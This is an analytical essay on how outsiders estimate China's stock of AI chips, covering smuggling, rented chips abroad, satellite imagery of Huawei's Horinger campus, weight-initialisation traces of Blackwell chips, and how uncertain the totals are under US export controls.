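IDC's total is an estimate, and if IDC also misses smuggled chips, they are absent from both the dataset's count and the total it is divided by. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites an IDC forecast for the end of 2025 that works out to about 1.05 million H100e. ChinaTalk estimates the compute inside China at 1.8 million. If ChinaTalk is right, and IDC was too low by the same proportion in earlier years, the dataset covered only about 6% to 12%.

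Coverage also depends on how hard people look. Pilz and colleagues had help from two Chinese-language analysts, whose work may have offset some of the extra secrecy. They also searched for machines from several years at once, so their test measures what could still be found at that point, which may be more or less than an analyst would have found in 2021.

Pilz and colleagues did not publish their methods for finding Chinese machines, or details that would identify the machines, because they wanted to protect their sources. Some Chinese websites had removed information or begun serving malware after public reports cited them. Other researchers can ask for the methods, but readers can't check the Chinese results themselves.

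Chinese owners often announce a machine's total speed, or its number of racks, without naming the chip, and some computing zones publish one figure for several data centres. The dataset includes 20% to 37% of the world's H100s and H200s, but only 2,000 of the more than 200,000 A800s and H800s that Chinese companies bought, and none of roughly a million H20s. The A800, H800 and H20 were made for legal sale in China, so it isn't only owners with something illegal to hide who leave out these details.

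### Do model developers still name their chips?

AI developers sometimes name their hardware when they publish a model. DeepSeek disclosed that it trained V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Moonshot disclosed that it used H800s for Kimi K2 and for K2.5, which came out in January 2026. Neither company was admitting to a violation of export controls, because Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until October 2023.

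They seem to have said less about newer chips. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a November 2026 analysis by Will DePue, lists hardware disclosures for those three models but none for six newer models that it links to Blackwell chips, including DeepSeek's V4 models and Kimi K3. The analysis is not a survey of model papers, so it may omit some disclosures.

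Alibaba was already saying little about which machines it used for training. Pilz and colleagues looked for the machines behind the largest Chinese training runs, including those for six of Alibaba's Qwen models. For all six, they found a machine that could have trained the model but no public report that it had. Yet DePue's analysis suggests that Alibaba trained its newest published Qwen models on older Hopper chips, so a company's silence doesn't reliably indicate whether it is using Blackwells.

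### Why owners keep quiet

American companies can disclose just as little. Pilz and colleagues' dataset includes 43% of the H100s that Meta reportedly owned at the end of 2024, but only 5% of Google's and none of Apple's. It includes 3% of ByteDance's Hopper chips and none of Tencent's. Companies have little reason to reveal their compute to rivals unless they want to impress customers or investors.

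Model developers often don't disclose which chips they use either. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. For more than 40% of them, it found no public indication of which chips were used.

Public information would probably have become scarcer even without export controls, because AI computing has moved from public institutions to companies. Companies' share of the computing power in the supercomputer dataset rose from 40% in 2019 to over 80% in 2025, and companies tend to publish less than universities and government laboratories.

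The Chinese government gives owners other reasons to stay silent. Its 2021 Data Security Law and the 2023 expansion of its counter-espionage law make it riskier to share sensitive information with foreigners. Beijing has also issued guidance to limit AI labs' use of foreign chips, according to CSET analysts McFaul and Bresnick in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. A lab that doesn't mention its Nvidia chips may therefore be hiding them from Beijing as well as Washington.

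Companies are much more open about using Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) quotes an advert in which the AI developer Zhipu boasts of training an image model entirely on domestic chips. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim. Epoch AI's best guess is that Chinese labs often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to pre-train large ones. An analyst who relied on company announcements would probably overestimate Huawei's role and underestimate Nvidia's.

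It is hard to say how much of the silence the chip controls caused. The best evidence that they caused some of it is that DeepSeek and Moonshot disclosed their H800s but apparently not their Blackwells. Commercial secrecy alone would not explain the difference, because it applies to both kinds of chip, but pressure from Beijing might, if it grew over the same period.

### Evidence that needs no cooperation

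Outsiders can learn some things whether or not an owner wants to tell them. Besides chip teardowns and trade records, they have used four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Quantity | Owner | Location | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Power capacity, and chips by estimate | Only with other records | Exact | Whether the building is running |
| Military procurement notices | What a unit asked for | The unit, if it got the chips | Seldom | Often described |
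| Financing filings | Exact, for one deal | The borrower, and sometimes the renter | Sometimes the city | Seldom |
| Traces in released models | Rough size of the training run | The model's developer, who may not own the chips | No | Training a named model |

### From cooling towers to chips

Data centres turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so their cooling equipment gives a rough idea of how much power they can use. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used this to estimate the compute at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. They worked in four steps:

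1. They bought satellite images and looked at the cooling units on each building. Buildings in the campus's north zone had few, so those probably don't hold powerful AI chips. Four finished buildings in the other two zones had many more.
2. From the type, size and number of cooling units, they estimated that these four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computers.
3. They looked for signs of use. One image seemed to show water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured "ghosts", which meant they were turning. Three of the four buildings were working by August 2026.
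4. They used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably in each building, allowing four months between sale and use.

The estimate was about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the power of the three working buildings at 170 megawatts, assuming that only about 76% of the racks are in use, the reported rate for the surrounding district.

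The high end of the interval is about four times the low end, even though researchers know exactly where the buildings are. One reason is that they can't see which chips are inside. The same 170 megawatts would run about 120,000 H100s, which would provide nearly 50% more compute than Cottier and Bye's estimate. They consider it plausible because the site would have used only 11% of the 910Cs that Huawei had sold. But that check relies on the same uncertain sales figures as the fourth step. The images also don't show who rents the chips or what the chips are computing.

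Satellites are most useful for large sites. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre hubs and found only two other campuses likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. ChinaTalk estimates that there are 1.8 million H100e in China, and three sites of Horinger's size would hold about 14% of them. Most of the rest are probably in smaller data centres, which are harder to find and to distinguish from ordinary ones.

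Huawei could make the method less reliable by covering its cooling equipment or mixing AI servers with ordinary ones. So far, neither the company nor local officials seem to have made much effort to hide Horinger. Land clearing began in October 2023 after an official ceremony. In September 2026 a local government announced that the fourth building had completed its acceptance filing, and Epoch AI used that notice to estimate that the building would open in December. If officials stopped publishing such notices, satellites would still show the buildings, but researchers would find it harder to tell who owned them and when they opened.

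American intelligence agencies presumably have sharper and more frequent images than researchers can buy, but even a sharper image of a building's roof would not show which chips are inside.

### What the Chinese military asks for

Procurement notices can show what a buyer wants the chips for. McFaul and Bresnick analysed thousands of AI-related notices that the Chinese military published over three years, and found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware. In May 2025, for example, a military research laboratory asked for 16 H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics using DeepSeek and Alibaba models. Another unit wanted 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer and required the supplier to be able to provide Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips.

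By May 2025 the United States had been restricting sales of the H100 to China for more than two years, yet the laboratory named the chip in a public notice. The controls evidently don't make every Chinese buyer secretive, perhaps because buying the chips doesn't break Chinese law.

A notice shows only what a unit asked for, and the supplier may never have found the chips. The 56 chips that C4ADS traced to universities and research institutes were at least recorded as purchases. McFaul and Bresnick say they can't judge the scale of the military's use of American chips from these documents. The military probably keeps its most sensitive purchases out of public notices already, and it could stop publishing the rest. Many notices also require domestic technology, so if requests for Nvidia chips disappeared, the military might have stopped buying them or only stopped publishing the requests.

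### A loan secured on 32 servers

Financing filings can be more precise, because a lender that accepts servers as collateral wants to know what they are and who is paying to use them. The Moonshot documents that Grunewald described come from a loan of this kind.

In 2026 the Beijing company Lingmeixin borrowed 200 million yuan ($30 million) from a local bank to buy 32 Super Micro servers with Nvidia B300 chips. According to filings reported by Bloomberg and relayed in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026), the servers are in Qingyang, a computing hub in western China, and Moonshot signed a deal in August to rent them for 432 million yuan. That is about $2 million per server, which Bloomberg estimated was roughly 350% more than the going US rate. The price suggests that Chinese companies still find the newest chips very hard to get.

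If each server has the usual eight chips, the deal covers 256 chips, or about 640 H100e. The documents give an owner, a city, a quantity and a supposed renter for a cluster that needs less than a megawatt and would be nearly impossible to spot from space. They do not show how the first Chinese seller got the servers, and Bloomberg could not establish whether anyone had a US export licence.

Moonshot disputes the documents. It says it has no business relationship with the owner and neither took part in nor approved the financing. A borrower might invent or exaggerate a contract with a well-known customer to get a loan, so the bank's acceptance of the contract does not prove it was real.

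After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. Somebody may have corrected a mistake or hidden an embarrassing fact, but either way, a researcher who looked a week later would have missed the connection. Analysts who use these filings need to save copies before asking anyone about them.

### Traces of Blackwells in released models

DePue's analysis uses evidence that developers probably did not know they were publishing. Before training a model, a developer fills it with random numbers. These depend on a starting number, called a seed, and on how the chip divides the work of generating them among its processor cores. Nvidia's B200 and B300 have 148 cores, while the GB200 and GB300 have 152. Training changes the numbers, but they can still faintly resemble the originals.

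Unemployment Labs searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and layouts for starting values that resembled the weights of published models. In a search that large, chance alone should produce a best match about 8 standard deviations above random noise. The strongest matches for six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group were between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it, and all of them indicated Blackwell chips. The method's results also agreed with developers' own hardware announcements for all 24 models checked this way.

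This is strong evidence that the developers used Blackwells to create the starting values, and good evidence that they used them for training too. The only alternative DePue identified is specially configured AMD hardware, which the United States also restricts. He ruled it out for one of the six models and considers it very unlikely for the others.

The traces don't show where the chips were or who owned them. A smuggled server in China would leave the same pattern as a rented one in Thailand, and the rental might have been legal. The H800, H100 and H200 also leave the same trace, so the method can't confirm that DeepSeek and Moonshot trained their earlier models on H800s, as they said, rather than on smuggled H100s.

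DePue estimated how many chips each training run needed from the size of the model and the amount of text it learned from:

chips ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens ÷ (chip speed × 35% × training time)

Active parameters are the weights that the model uses for each token, or piece of text. The 35% is the assumed share of the chip's top speed reached in training. For DeepSeek-V3, the formula gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. For Kimi K3, it gives 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwells, with a wider range of 1,000 to 8,000.

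The best estimates for the five separate runs add up to between 6,600 and 9,250 chips, or at most about 23,000 H100e. Even if all of them had been smuggled, they would make up less than 4% of Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute. The traces are good evidence of what a few leading labs did with some of their best chips, but not of how many chips are in China.

They also don't settle the argument over the Qingyang documents. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, before the reported rental deal, and K3's traces match a chip with 152 cores, while the B300 has 148. Moonshot must have had access to other Blackwells, whether or not it rented those 32 servers.

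The US government had already said so in July. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s and used others in Thailand, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). He published no technical evidence, but the traces DePue found nearly four months later fit his account of the chip. Officials seem to have known the type of chip, how Moonshot got access to it and one of the countries involved before public researchers could confirm even the type. That suggests the government can know much more than outsiders about a company it watches closely, though it doesn't show how well the government knows China's total compute.

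Developers could probably remove this evidence by generating the starting values on a different kind of chip, or avoid leaving it by keeping their weights private. *DeepSeek's Blackwell Gambit* (gentic.news), a weak secondary source, reports that US officials expected DeepSeek to try to erase signs of its Blackwell use. DePue has published his method, so other developers now know which traces to remove.

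## How uncertain is the total, and are the controls to blame?

No single kind of evidence shows how many AI chips China has, so analysts can only add up separate estimates for each channel, some much better than others.

### Adding up the channels

Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions totals nearly 300,000 H100e, which Epoch puts at about a quarter of the compute that China had bought legally or made itself by the end of 2025. That implies about 1.2 million H100e from legal purchases and domestic production. Adding Epoch's 90% interval for smuggled chips, 290,000 to 1.6 million, gives a total of roughly 1.5 to 2.8 million, or about 1.9 million using its median of 660,000. These totals are arithmetic on published figures rather than Epoch's own estimates, but they fit its remark that the median would be roughly a third of China's compute.

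The estimate of 1.2 million H100e looks about right. In a separate dataset, Epoch AI puts Chinese customers' share of the world's roughly 20 million H100e at just over 5%, or slightly more than 1 million. That dataset covers only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and ChinaTalk attributes another 200,000 H100e to smaller Chinese makers.

But the range of 1.5 to 2.8 million treats the 1.2 million as exact, and it leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's 90% intervals can fill both gaps:

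| Channel, to the end of 2025 | Median, H100e | Range, H100e | Low and high ends, compared with the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally (ChinaTalk) | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | −14% to +24% |
| Made in China (ChinaTalk) | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | −38% to +22% |
| Smuggled (Epoch AI) | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | −56% to +142% |
| Rented abroad (ChinaTalk) | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | −42% to +75% |

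The medians add up to about 3.05 million H100e. The low ends add up to 1.8 million and the high ends to 5.1 million, but that range is too wide, because the total would reach either end only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. ChinaTalk's own range for the total, 1.8 to 4.8 million, has the same problem, because it is almost exactly the sum of the ends of its four ranges.

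If the four errors are unrelated, they partly cancel. A rough way to combine them is to square each distance from the median, add the squares and take the square root. For the low side, in thousands of H100e:

√(65² + 344² + 370² + 426²) ≈ 660

The same calculation for the high side gives about 1,240. The total would then be 3.05 million H100e, with a range of 2.4 to 4.3 million. Without the rented chips, it would be about 2 million, with a range of 1.5 to 3 million.

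The errors are probably partly related. Some offset each other, since a Megaspeed chip that an analyst wrongly counts as smuggled may be missing from the count of rented chips. Others could add up, because the estimates rely on some of the same press reports. The range for Chinese-made chips may also be too narrow. If Huawei made only 200,000 Ascends in 2025, as Kessler told Congress, instead of the 800,000 that Epoch assumes, the total could fall by up to 460,000 H100e, which is more than ChinaTalk's low end allows for.

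All these figures count the chips China has acquired, whether or not they are working. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a chip when the seller records the revenue, which can be weeks or months before a data centre switches it on. ChinaTalk does not subtract chips that have burned out. These are also outsiders' estimates, and the US government may have a narrower range, especially for the rented chips.

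### Two checks on the total

ChinaTalk's second article estimated the total from demand and also reached 2.8 million H100e. It calculated that Chinese AI services keep about 237,000 H100e busy around the clock, which requires 431,000 H100e of installed chips at 55% utilisation. Training needs another 128,000, for a total of about 558,000. The author, Nick Corvino, then divided by 20%, his estimate of the share of all China's AI chips in use at any given moment. A share of 30% would give 1.9 million, and 10% would give 5.6 million.

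The last step seems to count idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes chips that are idle between requests or training runs. On Corvino's figures, only about 270,000 H100e would be busy at an average moment, and dividing that by 20% gives about 1.4 million. If he meant that 20% of chips are in regular service, 2.8 million is correct. The estimate can halve depending on how the 20% is read, so its agreement with the count of chips is not strong evidence for either.

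The other check is a Chinese government figure. A reader's comment on ChinaTalk's first article links to an official speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops (thousands of trillions of operations per second) at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, as IDC's are, it is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s, close to the low end of the range for chips inside China. Chinese officials may have left out smuggled chips, or counted them and found fewer than Epoch's median estimate.

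### Almost half is smuggled or rented

In November 2026 Grunewald estimated that smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. In the table above they make up 55%. If the estimates for smuggled and rented chips vary across their ranges while the others stay at their medians, their share ranges from about 40% to 70%.

An October 2026 report from the Institute for Progress (IFP) gave a similar share. *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026) reports that IFP put rented chips at 24% of Chinese AI companies' compute and smuggled chips at 22%. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) gives IFP's total for 2026 as 4.6 million H100e, so each channel would supply 1 million or slightly more. IFP expected the total to reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027 if the trends from before the November 2026 remote-access rule continued.

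*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis in December 2026, suggests that smuggling may be larger still. It says that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 and its share of the server and cooling, that is around 1.1 million H100s, and the figure in H100e would be higher if many were Blackwells. Part of the evidence is that China's records of server imports from Malaysia and Indonesia imply an average price of $350,000 to $450,000 per server, far more than an ordinary server costs. These prices are better evidence of smuggling than a gap between two countries' trade totals.

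They also compare the chips that leave Asian factories with those they can find in data centres outside China, and consistently find fewer in the data centres. This method doesn't depend on smugglers getting caught, but it needs a very accurate count of everybody else's chips. An error of just 3% in a world stock of 20 million H100e would be 600,000 H100e, almost as much as Epoch's median estimate for smuggling.

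Smuggled and rented chips account for most of the uncertainty about China's total. If analysts knew both quantities exactly, the range of 2.4 to 4.3 million would shrink by about 70%. The controls are clearly responsible for the smuggled part, since without them the same shipments would have been legal. They are responsible for only some of the rented part. ByteDance would want data centres near TikTok's users abroad even without the controls, but it would have had less reason to rent Nvidia chips in Johor if it could have bought them for use in China.

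### What happened when Washington stopped H20 sales?

Sales of Nvidia's H20 to China are the closest thing to a natural experiment, because the US government stopped this large, recorded trade almost overnight and later allowed it again. By April 2025 China had imported almost $18 billion of H20s, according to Epoch AI, or about 1.5 million chips, according to ChinaTalk. These equal only 224,000 H100e, because the H20's peak arithmetic speed is about 15% of the H100's. This measure understates their value for running finished models, which the H20 does about 20% faster than the H100, according to IFP.

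Chinese companies had wanted many more. Just before the government imposed the licence requirement, IFP counted another 1.3 million H20s on order for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, worth more than $16 billion. Nvidia's recorded sales of the H20 to China then fell to almost nothing. Between April and July, the Financial Times reported, smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of AI chips, which Epoch converts into about 24,000 chips or 44,000 H100e. The monthly rates are very different in money and chips, but not in compute:

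| Average per month | Legal H20s, February 2024 to April 2025 | Reported smuggling, April to July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Value | $1.3 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Chips | 107,000 | 8,000 |
| H100e | 16,000 | 15,000 |

The chips reportedly smuggled nearly matched the lost H20s in peak arithmetic speed because Epoch assumes that 55% of them were B200s, each about 17 times as fast as an H20 by that measure. The smuggled chips would have replaced much less of the H20s' capacity to run trained models.

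The table seems to show chips moving from a recorded channel to an unrecorded one, which fits the displacement argument, but it doesn't prove that the ban increased smuggling. Epoch estimates that smugglers were already moving about 17,000 H100e a month in the last quarter of 2024, before the ban. The $1 billion is only what reporters found, so the real flow after the ban was probably larger. Epoch estimates that three times as much compute was smuggled in 2025 as in 2024, but part of that increase comes from its assumption that some dealers became much bigger during the ban. Blackwells also became widely available in spring 2025, which would have attracted smugglers even without the ban.

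The loss of the recorded channel is much clearer than the growth of the unrecorded one. But the H20's sales records never showed much about how buyers used the chips. US rules barred the use of H20s in Chinese supercomputers above a certain size, which IFP calculated at about 2,700 chips. To comply, the three companies would have had to spread their 1.3 million new H20s across around 500 separate data centres. IFP thought that very unlikely, and suspected that Tencent had already broken the limit. It based this suspicion on the size of a model Tencent had trained, not on records of where Nvidia's chips had gone.

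The US lifted its ban on H20 sales in July 2025 and began granting licences in August, but sales did not recover. Epoch says demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall when the ban ended, which suggests that at least some buyers had been using them as a substitute for H20s. China then restricted H20 imports itself, and Epoch could not tell whether smuggling recovered.

### Did the controls cause Beijing's import limits?

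From the second half of 2025, recorded sales stayed low partly because of the Chinese government, whose role became even more important with the H200. BIS approved exports of more than 879,000 AI chips, but Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026. If Beijing had let in the rest, and most were H200s, more than 800,000 H100e would have arrived with a named buyer and a US licence, exceeding Epoch's median estimate of all the compute smuggled by the end of 2025.

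Whether the controls are to blame for that loss depends on why Beijing refused the chips. Rhodium Group describes the Chinese government as trying to forgo American chips to drive self-reliance. Chan, in written testimony to the House Select Committee on China, describes an aggressive pursuit of self-sufficiency in semiconductors. That drive began well before October 2022, but so did American restrictions. In 2019, three years before the controls on AI chips, the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, which gave China a strong reason to make its own chips.

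The timing of Beijing's import limits suggests that the US controls contributed to them. Nvidia legally delivered about one million chips to China in 2024, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Beijing already wanted self-sufficiency but allowed those imports. It restricted the H20 only after the United States had shown that it could cut off supply without warning.

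Huawei's growth could also explain the timing. It was making many more AI chips by late 2025, so a government that had always planned to replace imports now had enough domestic supply to limit them. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) finds that American controls correlate with faster Chinese chip production, but that correlation doesn't show which explanation is right. Most likely, Beijing would have favoured domestic chips eventually, and the controls made it act sooner and more strictly. If so, the controls are partly to blame for the missing H200 records, even though Washington had approved the sales.

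The import limits matter less for the total at the end of 2025. By then they had been in force for only a few months, while smugglers had been moving large numbers of chips for about two years.

### How much compute would China have had without the controls?

The number of chips Chinese companies would have bought in an open market can only be estimated roughly. Before the controls took full effect, China provided 21% of Nvidia's revenue. Of the 20 million H100e worldwide at the end of 2025, Google's custom chips made up nearly 4 million. If Chinese companies had bought 21% of the remaining 16 million, they would have had about 3.4 million H100e. In its assessment of the H200 decision, IFP also expected open sales to give China many more chips that were better than any it could make.

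The accuracy of outsiders' estimates of that total would have depended on the error in measuring open sales. The table below uses ChinaTalk's error range for legal purchases, −14% to +24%. The third row assumes that Huawei and other Chinese companies would have made just as many chips without the controls.

| Case, end of 2025 | Total, H100e | Range, H100e | Width of range | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
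| With the controls | 3.05 million | 2.4–4.3 million | 1.9 million | −22% to +41% |
| Open sales only | 3.4 million | 2.9–4.2 million | 1.3 million | −14% to +24% |
| Open sales and the same domestic production | 4.3 million | 3.7–5.1 million | 1.4 million | −14% to +19% |

In this calculation, the controls left China with less compute but made outside estimates of it less precise, both in H100e and as a percentage of the total. Under open sales, China would have had to buy about 5 million H100e before the range of estimates became as wide as it is now.

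The third row is also relevant to the dispute over whether China would have built its own chips without the controls. That dispute makes little difference to the uncertainty at the end of 2025, because outsiders can estimate Chinese production better than they can estimate smuggling. It will matter more as Huawei's share grows.

The comparison probably overstates how well outsiders could measure open sales, though. Without the chip models that Nvidia made only for China, analysts would have had to guess the country's share of worldwide sales, as they do for the A100, and the China figures in Nvidia's old accounts could be nearly a third too low. If outsiders could measure open sales only to within 30%, they would know China's total no more precisely than they do now.

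The US government could have narrowed the range by asking Nvidia for its sales records, but nobody has a comparable list of smuggled chips. The controls may therefore have reduced what the government could learn more than what outside researchers could learn, even if officials never used all the information available to them.

### Which errors matter?

Whether an estimate of China's compute is good enough depends on its use. Three uses come up most often in the debate.

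Relative error matters most for judging the size of the American lead, because people usually state the lead as a ratio. Five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute, or at least 14 million H100e, according to Epoch AI. That is 3.3 to 5.9 times China's total, which is between 2.4 and 4.3 million. Both sides' figures are slightly too high for this comparison, because they both include chips that Chinese companies rent from American ones. CSIS, however, describes one aim of American policy as widening the absolute gap, which is about 11 million H100e. An error of a million in China's total changes that gap by only 9%.

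The ratio depends more on what is counted than on measurement errors. If China's total includes only the chips in Epoch's ownership data, the five companies have about 14 times as much compute. ServerNews reports that IFP estimates a 16-fold American advantage in compute for training alone, yet finds Chinese models only about six and a half months behind. Agreeing on which chips to compare would therefore help more in judging the lead than a better count of smuggled chips.

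Policy could also change the American lead by more than the current uncertainty. Rhodium Group expects the lead in 2027 to be 12 times instead of 6 times if the US cracks down strictly on smuggling and remote access and ends H200 licences.

No estimate of the national total, however accurate, can warn officials of one very large training run. DePue estimated that Kimi K3 needed 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwells, or at most about 7,500 H100e. An error of 1% in a total of 3 million H100e would be 30,000 H100e, enough for four such runs at once. Officials would need to know which chips are in the same place and who is using them. For a run many times larger, satellite images of a new data centre would probably be more useful than any sales record.

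The type of chip matters too. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* describes Huang's argument that China could make up for weaker chips by using four or ten times as many, and responds that a single total gives only part of the picture. Chinese developers need their best chips, including smuggled Blackwells, for training. CNAS (2025) estimated that smuggled chips supplied 10% of the training compute that China acquired in 2024 (range 1% to 40%), but only 6% of the compute for running models (range 1% to 30%). These ranges are very wide, but smuggling, the channel outsiders measure worst, seems to matter most for training, which is the activity they most want to know about.

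**Setting a baseline for a verified agreement.** If China and the United States agreed to limit AI compute, inspectors would need to know how many chips each side had at the start. The absolute error matters because it determines how many chips a government could hide. Suppose China declared 1.6 million H100e, the figure in its official speech. That is within the range of 1.5 to 3 million for chips inside the country, so inspectors would have no good reason to reject it. But if the true figure were 3 million, China would have 1.4 million H100e outside the agreement, enough for more than 180 simultaneous training runs the size of Kimi K3's.

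Smuggled chips would be the hardest part of that baseline to establish. Inspectors could ask Nvidia for the serial numbers of the chips it had sold legally to China, and data-centre operators in Malaysia about rented ones. They could also visit Huawei's suppliers if the agreement allowed it. Nvidia has serial numbers for the smuggled chips too, but its records link them to customers in other countries. To identify them by elimination, inspectors would have to locate nearly all the other Nvidia chips in the world.

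### Is better visibility always safer?

Better visibility would help with all three uses, but it could also make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses how many safety precautions to take, and more precautions slow it down. They found that the risk of disaster can rise as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut safety to stay ahead, though a team that knows it has a large lead can be careful. The model deals with capability rather than chip counts, and its teams can't negotiate. Governments can negotiate, but they would find it much harder to verify any agreement to slow down without good estimates.
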